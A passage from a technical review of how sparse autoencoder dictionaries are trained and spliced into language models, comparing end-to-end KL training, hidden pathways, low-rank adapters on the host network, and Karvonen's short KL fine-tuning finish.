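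Training for reconstruction does not guarantee seed stability, however. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M by reconstruction alone, and fewer than 2% of the live latents recurred across three seeds. Their criterion was strict, requiring both the encoder and decoder directions to match. A small penalty on the dictionary's weights raised the share to about 35%. They suspect this was mostly because the penalty killed the great majority of the latents, leaving a dictionary of more suitable size. So an unstable dictionary has not necessarily found a foreign pathway. The evidence against the KL-only loss is that it did worse than the two alternatives in the same set-up.

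### Why frozen weights do not fix the pathway

A network can compute differently without any change to its weights, because the vector it receives affects which units switch on. The weights define a response to every possible vector, including vectors that no text ever produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A layer receives four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and has three ReLU units:

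$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the three units' activations is positive. The natural inputs of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates only $u_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates only $u_2$. Natural inputs of class B activate none of the units. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B input $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This leaves $u_1$ and $u_2$ at zero but raises $u_3$ to 0.5, so the network outputs "A". That is the intended output, and the weights haven't changed, but it was produced by $u_3$, which no natural input of either class activates.

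Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They distinguish it from harmless departures, such as an error in a direction that later layers ignore, and stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The example above is fine as a way to make the network output "A" but misleading as evidence of how it normally does so. They also found that an ordinary sparse dictionary's reconstructions fall outside the natural distribution of activations, so the conditions for a hidden pathway exist even before anyone trains on the output. Similarly, the tagged protein FtsQ works but forms abnormal complexes.

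Gradient descent seems to use such pathways when they are the easier way to change the model's answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether training uses them by planting some in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. The planted pathways stay silent on every test prompt and fire only when a later layer receives something unusual. Liu and Chen then froze the weights and trained an intervention on one activation to change the model's answer, for instance from "he" to "she". When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal activity, 81–100% of the successful interventions in the pronoun task depended on them. In a subject–verb agreement task on GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, at most about 7% did.

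Liu and Chen's remedy resembles the later-layer terms. On GPT-2, they penalized activations in later MLPs that fell outside their natural range. The share of pronoun successes that depended on the planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate dropped from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked only when the model's own route was available. When they barred the intervention from the directions that carry the real signal, almost all of the remaining pronoun successes still went through the planted pathways.

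These pathways were artificial, and in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the test misses pathways in which each unit stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. It is unclear whether a trained dictionary is more or less likely than these interventions to use abnormal pathways. A dictionary the size of Braun and colleagues' has about 71 million trainable weights, while Liu and Chen's intervention trained a single direction, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2. But the dictionary has to work on all kinds of text, which rules out many tricks that would work on one task.

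Their results support looking at later layers. In the pronoun task, the distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbors was worse than chance at identifying the successes that used a planted pathway. Reconstruction error at the splice could fail in the same way.

Squared error is also flawed at later layers, because a small mismatch can still matter to the computation. Braun and colleagues abandoned it at layer 6 for the same reason. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes such a case with transcoders, which stand in for MLPs. Without one of the training terms, the error in the model's hidden states stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose when the experimenters used transcoders in only some of the layers. It rose most when those were the final layers.

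### Goodhart's law

By 2024, researchers commonly judged dictionaries by their loss gap, and Braun and colleagues trained on something very close to it. They raise the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that an explanation of a network ought to account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it is right to optimize for that directly.

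The reply is right that a large loss gap means the dictionary has missed something the network uses, and that closing the gap is a real improvement. But a small gap isn't necessarily enough. The KL-only dictionary matched the local one on loss gap and beat it on L0, but did worse on the two checks that its loss did not include. Adding the later-layer terms implies that output alone is too weak a target, but it also makes later-layer error a target, so Goodhart's objection applies to that error too. The useful evidence has to come from measures that nobody trained on.

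One such measure is the influence of single latents. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested layer-6 dictionaries of all three types, chosen to have about 30 active latents per token. They pushed the activation along the direction of a randomly chosen latent that was inactive in the text, and measured how much the predictions changed. If end-to-end training finds functionally important latents, as the original paper's title says, pushing along them should change the output more than pushing along local latents. But the KL-only latents changed it least. Latents trained with later-layer terms had less effect than local ones for short pushes and about the same effect for long pushes.

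Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to KL-only directions being spread more evenly through the activation space, while GPT-2 responds mostly to directions along which its activations vary. They add that comparing dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end dictionaries preserve more performance at the same L0. Even so, end-to-end training seems to ensure that the dictionary as a whole is important, not that each latent is.

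They also pushed activations along the direction of each dictionary's own reconstruction error. For end-to-end dictionaries, the output barely changed up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two typical activations at this layer are about 82 apart. Training had placed the error in directions to which GPT-2 is insensitive, as the formula for small errors would suggest, but that insensitivity does not extend to larger errors.

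A dictionary can also reach a low loss gap when some of its parts are never trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with versions in which some parts stay frozen at random values, and the two do about equally well on cross-entropy and KL divergence. Those dictionaries were not trained on the network's output, but the result still weakens any argument that a good score on these measures shows the latents are meaningful.

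The loss gap can even be negative. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) choose for each token the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the actual next token, and splice their dictionary in there. With 64 active latents, the loss of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 0.20 nats lower than without the dictionary. They attribute this to the dictionary removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, though some of the gain may come from using the correct token to choose the layer. Either way, Braun and colleagues' KL loss would rightly count this improvement as an error, because the network no longer behaves like the original.

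### Can people still interpret the latents?

To check that the gains had not come at the expense of readable latents, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each dictionary on the basis of five strongly activating examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the description to predict the latent's activations on 20 more examples, and the accuracy of the prediction was the score. They compared local dictionaries with those trained on KL plus later layers:

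| Basis of comparison | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar L0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Similar loss gap | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Positive numbers mean the end-to-end dictionary scored higher. Only the differences of 0.08 and 0.10 are statistically significant. Sparsity probably explains them, since the end-to-end dictionary reaches a given loss gap with far fewer active latents and its advantage disappears when L0 is similar. The scores therefore give no sign that end-to-end training makes latents less interpretable. But the comparison left out the KL-only dictionary, whose pathways are suspect, and a latent could score well by responding to a clear theme in the text even if the original network doesn't use it.

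The individual latents suggest that the local dictionary draws finer distinctions than the end-to-end one. It had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "issued by", while the end-to-end dictionary's latents covered the word in a broad range of contexts. Finer distinctions help to reconstruct an activation, but many may have little effect on the network's next-token prediction.

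### Larger models and shorter training

The main obstacle to using the method on larger models was the amount of compute it required. A researcher training post-hoc dictionaries can run the host network once, only as far as the layer of interest, then store and shuffle the activations and use them for many dictionaries. End-to-end training requires running the whole host network at every step. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that for six dictionaries at a middle layer, this could multiply the compute needed to collect activations by 48.

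Karvonen's solution was to train on reconstruction first and bring in the output only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is reset on every batch so that the two terms contribute equally. On Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, this short finish cut the loss gap by 20–50%. On Gemma it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, in about half the time, and did worse with 20. Scores on later benchmarks were mixed. McDougall and colleagues' brief tuning of some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on the output follows the same pattern.

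Karvonen found that a rank-2 adjustment to the finished dictionary, a very small change to its weights, gave more than half of the benefit of end-to-end training. This suggests that most of the reduction in the loss gap comes from a simple correction to latents that reconstruction had already found, which leaves less reason to worry that training has produced an unrelated set. Karvonen also keeps a reconstruction term at the splice, because several activation paths can lead to the same output and KL alone doesn't distinguish between them.

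*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also trains its corrections on both reconstruction (how well each layer's output matches the original) and replacement (how well the whole substituted model predicts). Transcoders in that comparison had reconstruction errors within the range of the alternatives built from the MLPs' own neurons, but substantially higher KL divergence, so a good score on one measure is a poor guide to the other.

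Training on KL divergence alone has worked less well at scale. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some by reconstruction and some by KL divergence. The interpretability scores of the KL dictionaries stopped improving after about 72 million tokens, while those of reconstruction dictionaries with 50 active latents kept improving with more data. They also tested coverage by checking whether any single latent could separate, for example, married users from divorced ones. For the KL dictionaries, coverage fell as training data increased.

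They suggest that the KL objective may be too easy. That would fit the formula for small errors, because little gradient remains to shape the rest of the dictionary once the predictions are nearly right. The result concerns one layer of one model and isn't direct evidence about pathways, but it extends the doubts about KL-only training to a model about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small.

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who worked on the 2024 paper, have since turned to a different approach. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split a small language model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts. They require the model to still give the right output when an adversary removes any combination of the parts that a given input supposedly doesn't need. A set of parts that works only under the conditions of training would fail this test. They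 report that their method holds up better than end-to-end trained methods when evaluation conditions differ from training conditions.

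## Fine-tuning the network around a frozen dictionary

Post-hoc and end-to-end training adjust the dictionary and leave the host network's weights alone. Chen and colleagues instead froze finished dictionaries and trained small additions to the host network so that it predicted better from the dictionaries' reconstructions. This closed 30–55% of the loss gap on Google's Gemma 2 models, but researchers then study a modified network. How much it differs from the original depends largely on where the additions go.

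### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a network. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a small trainable correction beside it. For a $d \times k$ matrix $W_0$ with input $v$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0 v + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAv$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a correction to the output. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, and a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 24,576, about 4% as many.

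Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapted network is at first identical to the original. After training, a researcher can merge the correction into $W_0$, or subtract it to recover the original matrix. Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory, and adapters shrank the file stored for each new GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For interpretability, it is more useful that the original network remains available.

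Chen and colleagues splice in a dictionary and train the adapters to minimize

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \text{KL}(\hat{y}_\Theta, y)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the entries of the $A$ and $B$ matrices, $\hat{y}_\Theta$ is the prediction of the adapted network with the dictionary spliced in, and $y$ is the prediction of the original network. This is the same target as in Braun and colleagues' KL-only loss, but the gradient now updates the adapters. The dictionary and all the original weights stay fixed. At the first step the adapters contribute nothing, so the loss is exactly the divergence that splicing causes.

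### Adapters after the splice or on every layer

Suppose the dictionary sits after layer 12, and only the layers above it, which use its reconstruction, have adapters. The layers up to that point keep their original weights, so on any given text the dictionary receives the same activations as it would in the original network, and the same latents are active at the same strengths. If a researcher has worked out from the original network what a latent responds to, that description still holds.

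If every layer has adapters, the activations that the dictionary reads also change. Training can then lower the KL divergence by shifting them toward values that the dictionary reconstructs well. A latent may become active on text where it used to be inactive, so the researcher would have to check the latents' descriptions again.

| | Adapters only after the splice | Adapters on all layers |
|---|---|---|
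| Activations the dictionary reads | Same as in the original network | Changed |
| Latents active on a given text | Same | May differ |
| Effect of a latent on later layers | May differ | May differ |
| Suitable dictionaries | TopK or JumpReLU | TopK |

Adapting only the layers after the splice would be like leaving a tagged protein unchanged and altering its partners until they bind it better. Adapting every layer would be like altering the protein too.

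The last row of the table follows from how each dictionary limits its active latents. JumpReLU uses thresholds, so the number of active latents (L0) depends on the dictionary's input activations. Adapters before the splice could push more latents over their thresholds. This would improve the reconstruction and lower the KL divergence, and the loss would not penalize the extra latents. Karvonen describes this as cheating on sparsity.

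A penalty on L0 is not a simple fix because L0 is a count, which stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers who train JumpReLU dictionaries use an approximate gradient instead. One could presumably add such a penalty here, but the KL objective doesn't include one. TopK dictionaries don't need the penalty because they keep $k$ latents for any input. Chen and colleagues therefore put adapters on all layers when the dictionary is TopK, but only on layers after the splice when it is JumpReLU.

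### What the adapters can restore

Even when the latents are the same as before, their effects may not be. Take a weight matrix that reads the spliced activation directly, and ignore normalization and the factor $\alpha/r$. With $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, the original network computes

$$W_0 x = W_0 \hat{x} + W_0 \epsilon$$

while the adapted network, which receives only the reconstruction, computes

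$$W_0 \hat{x} + BA\hat{x}$$

The two agree when $BA\hat{x} = W_0\epsilon$. The adapter can therefore help by using the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to estimate what the missing error would have contributed. It can restore only the part of the error that is predictable from $\hat{x}$.

Some of this is harmless. If the reconstructions are consistently a little too short, an adapter can scale them up without changing what any latent means. But suppose the dictionary has a latent for legal documents and fails to capture formal tone, which usually occurs with them. The adapter can learn to add the usual effect of formal tone whenever the legal latent is active. This improves predictions, but the latent now has an effect that came from another part of the activation in the original network. An experimenter who switched the latent off would see the formal wording disappear and might wrongly conclude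 that the latent also produces formal wording in the original network.

Adapters after the splice preserve what each latent responds to, but they may change its downstream effects. This matters most in circuit work, where researchers want to know what those effects are.

### How much of the loss gap closes

Chen and colleagues ran their broadest tests on Gemma Scope, the JumpReLU dictionaries that Google DeepMind published for Gemma 2. They placed the adapters after the splice and varied the dictionary's sparsity and width, the layer, the size of the host network and the rank of the adapters. Training on 15 million tokens, about 4% of what Braun and colleagues used for each of their GPT-2 dictionaries, closed 30–55% of the loss gap. A gap of 0.08 nats, for example, would shrink to between 0.036 and 0.056.

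Adapting a single layer gave 88% of the improvement. This is reassuring because a low-rank correction in one layer can reorganize the network's computation much less than corrections throughout. It also fits the idea that much of the damage from splicing is predictable and that one layer can compensate for it. A researcher who wants to know what adaptation has changed could adapt just one layer, accepting a slightly larger loss gap to have only that layer to examine.

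The effect of adaptation varied a good deal around the average, and on 37% of tokens the loss was higher than with splicing alone. On some of these tokens, the splice may have accidentally raised the probability of the correct answer, and adaptation would undo that gain by moving the network back toward the original. Measuring each token's KL divergence from the original network could distinguish these cases from new errors, which the per-token loss can't do.

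Chen and colleagues also found that their adaptation method reached the same loss as end-to-end training 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma-2-2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B. This is probably mainly because adaptation needs the full network only for a short final stage.

Changing the host network is faster, but it does not always give the best final result. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training finished with a lower loss, so a researcher with enough compute could get a smaller gap there without changing the host. Karvonen later found that briefly tuning the dictionary did slightly better than adapting all layers in the setting he tested, which also removes much of the argument that changing the host saves compute.

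### Interpretability scores and steering

A smaller loss gap helps only if the latents remain useful. Chen and colleagues tested the latents with SAEBench, a set of tasks for comparing dictionaries, and reported improvements after adaptation. One task, sparse probing, measures how well single latents indicate a known concept. Others measure whether removing selected latents stops a classifier from detecting its target concept.

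Sparse probing scores depend only on the latents' activations. Adapters after the splice leave those activations unchanged on a given text, so they cannot change the score. If the score rises with adapters on all layers, the host network has started to produce activations that suit the dictionary better. This improves the pairing of dictionary and adapted network, but it doesn't show that the dictionary describes the original network any better.

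The changes were also small, and some of the measures are weak. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionaries with frozen random parts also kept high automated interpretability scores. When the decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, the scores matched those of fully trained dictionaries. A small rise on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that the latents have become more meaningful.

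Chen and colleagues also report better steering. To steer a network, an experimenter adds a latent's direction to the activation, for example to make the network write more about the latent's topic. The effect depends on the later layers, so even adapters after the splice can change it. Better steering is useful to someone who wants to control the adapted network, but it is weaker evidence about what the latent does in the original network, since the adapters may have given the latent part of its new influence.

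### Several dictionaries at once

Adaptation helps most when a researcher splices in several dictionaries. With seven at once, it cut the loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78, which raises the probability of the correct token on a typical prediction from about 0.04% to about 6%. This made the network usable again as a language model. The damage from splicing evidently depends on more than the number of dictionaries, since the five in Llama-3.1-8B had raised the loss even further.

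The safer placement of adapters is available only for the first dictionary in the stack, because any adapter between the first and second splices changes the second dictionary's input. A researcher could put adapters only after the last splice, but by then the activations have passed through every imperfect reconstruction, and adapters can't restore information that was completely lost. Even without adapters, the later dictionaries don't receive the original activations, because the first splice has already changed them.

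Circuit tracing usually avoids this by keeping the host frozen, adding the reconstruction errors back and fixing the attention patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the resulting explanation leaves out what determines where the network moves information. An adapted host can run on any text using reconstructions alone. But the score of 2.78 nats is for a heavily modified system, and the more fine-tuning changes the host, the less safely a researcher can attribute its circuits to the original network.

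### Did the network stay the same?

Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that adaptation changes the host network little. They found that adaptation brought activations after the splice slightly closer to those of the original network. They also ran standard benchmarks with the dictionary removed and the adapters left in place.

Adaptation therefore seems to have avoided the drift in later activations seen with Braun and colleagues' KL-only dictionaries. But the activations moved only slightly closer to their original values while the loss gap shrank by a third to a half, so most of the improvement did not come from restoring the activations as a whole. The adapters may have corrected a few directions that strongly affect the output, which would hardly change the total distance. They may also have changed how later layers respond to activations that are still wrong. We cannot distinguish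 these explanations by measuring distances, and a latent that now produces the effect of a missing component could even bring the activations closer.

The benchmark results with the dictionary removed include MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions:

| Host network | Original | Adapted, dictionary removed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 50.0% | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 68.8% | −1.2 |

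These scores rule out serious damage. The test is harder than it looks because the adapters learned to correct reconstructions but now receive complete activations. The layer therefore computes $W_0x + BAx$, even though $W_0x$ alone would be correct. If the unneeded $BAx$ term were large and badly placed, the scores would probably have fallen much further.

A model can keep nearly the same score even when many of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues examined compressed language models, most of which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. Accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Yet with one 4-bit method, 8–16% of MMLU answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips.

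A disturbed model has more ways to become wrong than to become right, but the gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers are easier to change. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's top two options. When Llama-2-70B answered correctly, its preferred option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability, compared with 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. The 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones, and a fair share of the changed wrong answers became correct.

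MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a drop of 1.2 points on Gemma-2-9B is a net loss of about 170 correct answers. The number of answers that changed could be 170 or well over a thousand, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Adaptation may change fewer answers than compression does, because it trains the network to match the original's predictions, but that training happens with the dictionary in place and the benchmark is run without it.

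Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare two models' outputs directly. A claim that the network is still the same needs distance metrics, because capability metrics only show whether it is still capable. Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models with many flips did noticeably worse in open-ended conversation, even when their multiple-choice scores had barely changed.

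KL divergence is the obvious way to measure how far fine-tuning moves the network's predictions, because the original network can supply its own predictions for any text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates KL divergence to changed decisions across 802 compressed and perturbed configurations. The rate at which the most likely token changes follows a power law in the square root of the KL divergence, but the rate at a given KL depends on the text. On grade-school math problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so the same average KL means fewer changed tokens than on ordinary prose. Anyone who measures an adapted network this way should therefore use the kind of text they intend to study.

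Even if the KL divergence were zero with the dictionary removed, the adapters might have no effect on complete activations but still change what the latents cause when the dictionary is in place. Scores measured with the dictionary removed describe only the adapted network, whereas the researcher's conclusions usually concern the network and dictionary together.

### The case for studying a modified network

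Chen and colleagues concede that interpretability research usually studies a frozen model, and that their method changes the model. Karvonen raises the same objection, noting that many researchers would rather analyze the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues reply that splicing in a dictionary already changes the network's behavior, and that the adapted network and dictionary together are more faithful to the original network than the unadapted pair.

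A researcher who has to run the network on reconstructions must choose between two imperfect substitutes for the original, and the adapted network's predictions are closer to the original's. It is less clear that the adapted network is also the better guide to how the original works. Where the dictionary has missed something, the unadapted network fails visibly, whereas the adapted one may compensate by giving other latents extra effects. The unadapted network's larger loss gap is therefore more informative about what the dictionary lacks.

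The reply is strongest when people will use the adapted pair itself. A company could in principle deploy a network that always runs through a dictionary, in order to monitor or control it. It would then matter little whether the latents had the same effects in an earlier version. Chen and colleagues lean toward this view in their plain-language summary, which describes training the model to use the interpretable concepts more faithfully and gaining confidence about what "this modified model" is doing. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from explaining a model that already exists.

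Chen and colleagues may also have become more cautious about the side effects. In the abstract of their January 2025 preprint, they describe adapting several dictionaries at once without harming the model's general capabilities. The abstract they published at the ICML conference that year keeps the claim about several dictionaries but drops the one about capabilities. They don't explain the change, but the 9B model's lower MMLU score would be one reason for it.

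### When the change is the point

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used nearly the same method to change the network. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1. They trained a TopK dictionary on the output of one of the model's middle MLPs, froze the dictionary, inserted it into the model, and added adapters to every layer. The loss was again the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the dictionary. They then removed the dictionary and kept the adapters.

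With the dictionary removed, the average score on six math and science benchmarks rose from 41.18% to 48.06%. If the adapters had only accommodated the dictionary, removing it should have left the score about the same as at the start or slightly lower. By this measure, the training by Wang and colleagues, which used about a dollar's worth of computing, produced a substantially different network.

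The size of the gain is uncertain. Three of the benchmarks are math competitions with only 30 or 40 problems each, and nine more correct answers on those account for two-thirds of the rise in the average. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing dictionary instead of training one from scratch, the same host reached only 44.73%. But they made dozens of variants, with dictionaries from different layers and different versions of the model, and every one scored above 44%. Some improvement is therefore much better supported than the exact figure.

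The cause is harder to establish, because the loss contains no reward for correct answers. Wang and colleagues believe that the dictionary captures reasoning abilities already present in the network and that adapting the network to the dictionary brings them out. To test this, they counted the latents at each layer that were active only at the markers that open and close the model's reasoning. The counts did not predict which layer would work best. The dictionary from layer 18 had no such latents but gave the highest score, 49.42%, while the one from layer 19 had the most, five, and scored 47.66%. They argue that the overall pattern across layers still matches, because the counts and the scores both form three clusters, but this is weak evidence when no layer has more than five such latents.

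Their comparison model without a dictionary scored 39.00%, which they take as proof that the dictionary is essential. But that model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the problems and their answers, so it differed in its training objective as well as in lacking a dictionary. An exact sham control is hard to build because, without a dictionary, the adapted network starts out identical to its target, so the KL divergence is zero and the adapters get no training signal. A closer control would splice in a dictionary with random directions, or noise of the same size as the reconstruction error, and train the adapters against that.

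Another result suggests that the gain may not depend on a close fit between network and dictionary. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on two related Qwen models and attached them to the DeepSeek model without further training. The DeepSeek model scored 47.86% and 47.54%, about as well as with adapters made for it. They see this as evidence of a portable reasoning ability. The gain could also come from a general change in how the model writes its answers, and they cite research in which small updates that only taught a new output format produced large gains in reasoning.

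Chen and colleagues' MMLU scores changed by about a point, while Wang and colleagues' average changed by seven. The experiments differ in the host, the benchmarks and the training text, and Wang and colleagues adapted the layers before the splice as well as those after it. Their training examples also contained only the final answer, where the model would normally write out its reasoning. Any of these could explain the difference in scores. Evidently, a KL objective that compares predictions on one kind of text while the dictionary is in place does not guarantee that the network will behave as before on other tasks once the dictionary is removed.

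## Adjusting the dictionary or the network: a direct comparison

Training the dictionary on the network's output and fine-tuning the network around the dictionary both narrow the loss gap. Results from separate papers don't show which method works better, because the dictionaries, networks and amounts of training all differ. Karvonen ran both methods on the same dictionary in Gemma-2-2B. If changing the dictionary alone works as well, a researcher has little reason to alter the network under study.

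### A short finish on the network's output

Karvonen's recipe adds a KL term to the reconstruction loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run. On every batch, he sets the weight of that term to

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The raw sizes of the reconstruction error and the KL divergence differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalized the activations. This weight makes the two terms equal. The loss is their average, so it stays about as large as the reconstruction loss was before the switch. Earlier settings, such as a sparsity penalty, should therefore still work, and nobody has to choose the KL term's weight by hand.

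McDougall and colleagues, who used a version of this loss for a few Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, specify that $\alpha$ counts as a constant when computing gradients. Without this rule, $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ would simply equal the reconstruction error, and the KL term would have no effect on training. With it, the KL term's gradient is

$$\alpha \nabla \text{KL} \approx \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \; \nabla \log \text{KL}$$

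so training responds to proportional reductions in the divergence, even when the divergence is already small.

Karvonen also tried running the final stage of training with the KL term alone. The loss on held-out text was almost the same, but the reconstruction error on the training text was much larger. Including the reconstruction term therefore barely reduces predictive performance, and it limits how far the dictionary's output can move from the original activation.

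### Against full end-to-end training

The short final stage, which closed 20–50% of the loss gap, roughly matched full end-to-end training in about half the time. For this comparison, Karvonen trained every dictionary on 500 million tokens, some with KL plus reconstruction from the start. Braun and colleagues' method was slightly different, since neither of their losses compares activations where the dictionary is spliced in.

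On Pythia-160M, a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, 80 of them active per token, did slightly better with the short finish than with full end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the short finish did worse than full end-to-end training only at the sparsest setting.

That setting allowed 20 active latents, and the dictionary had not converged. Karvonen suggests that such sparse dictionaries may need more data or a different learning rate. With so few active latents, a dictionary may have to change many of its directions to improve the output, which would take longer than a small correction. With 160 active latents, reconstruction training alone matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training, and the short finish improved on it further.

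The time saving could be larger, because Karvonen ran the whole host network even during the reconstruction phase. He estimates that the saving can easily exceed 90% when the host is large or when several dictionaries share the same stored activations.

### Against adapters on the host

Karvonen started from a trained TopK dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and 80 active per token. He then either tuned the dictionary or trained rank-16 adapters on the host network, each for 25 million tokens. Tuning the dictionary gave a slightly lower loss than adapters on all layers and a much lower loss than adapters only on the layers after the splice.

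The small advantage over adapters on all layers may not hold in other settings. Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss, and they used rank 64 for their speed comparison. The dictionary also has roughly 300 million trainable weights, many more than rank-16 adapters have. Calling the result a tie is safer, but even a tie favors tuning the dictionary if the aim is to explain the original network.

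Adapters after the splice still have the advantage of leaving every latent's activations unchanged. Tuning the whole dictionary also changes the encoder, so different latents may become active on the same text. In the TopK dictionaries, the encoder's weights changed, though less than the decoder's.

### Do the methods all correct the same error?

Karvonen also tried placing a small trainable component between the dictionary and the rest of the host. One version was a low-rank linear map added to the reconstruction:

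$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

$U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, like those of a low-rank adapter. The other version replaced the linear map with a small two-layer network. Each version gave about 60% of the improvement from tuning the whole dictionary.

The linear version is really a change to the decoder. Substituting $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$ gives

$$y = (I + UV)W_{\text{dec}}\,z + (I + UV)\,b_{\text{pre}}$$

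which is an ordinary dictionary with the same activations $z$ and slightly different directions. A researcher can therefore get about 60% of the benefit without changing either the host network or which latents are active.

Karvonen's rank-2 adapter on the dictionary's weights is an even smaller change, and it gave more than half of the benefit. If it covers both the encoder and the decoder, it has about 270,000 trainable weights, less than 0.1% of the dictionary's total, and can shift the decoder directions only within a single plane.

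These gains were not additive. When Karvonen tuned the dictionary and then trained one of the small components on top, the loss barely improved further. He concludes that reconstruction training finds good latents but leaves a common, easily corrected error, which all these methods remove.

The fact that the gains don't add up is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Changing the decoder can do anything that a linear map after the dictionary can do, so once tuning has found the best decoder, the linear map can't improve on it, whatever kind of error it would have corrected on its own. The two-layer network is more informative, since no change to the decoder can fully reproduce it. Karvonen says that host adapters also added little to the other methods, but the combination he describes in detail involves only the small components. The host adapter result matters more for deciding whether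 to change the network.

The rank-2 result is better evidence that much of the error is simple. But full tuning beat a rank-64 adapter on the dictionary, so part of the improvement requires a more complicated change. A little over half of the gain seems to come from correcting one simple error.

Karvonen does not identify the error, but the approximation for small errors rules out the most obvious candidate, an average mistake that every token shares. Suppose the output were equally sensitive to errors on every token, with a fixed matrix $G$ describing how much each direction matters. With the activations $z$ fixed, the decoder that minimizes the KL divergence would satisfy

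$$G \; \mathbb{E}[\epsilon z^\top] = 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Fully converged reconstruction training already makes $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon z^\top]$ zero, so changing the decoder would not help. The fact that it does help suggests that sensitivity varies between tokens, and that the correction improves reconstruction where errors matter most. The errors may also be too large for the approximation, or reconstruction training may have stopped too early.

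In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues froze their encoder and trained only the decoder on reconstruction plus KL. The divergence fell from 495 to 98 on their scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK dictionary. The predictions made with their dictionary started out unusually far from the original ones, so such a large drop is unlikely elsewhere.

A change to the decoder can also imitate a host adapter. If the reconstruction becomes $(I + M)\hat{x}$, a later weight matrix $W_0$ produces

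$$W_0(I + M)\hat{x} = W_0\hat{x} + W_0M\hat{x}$$

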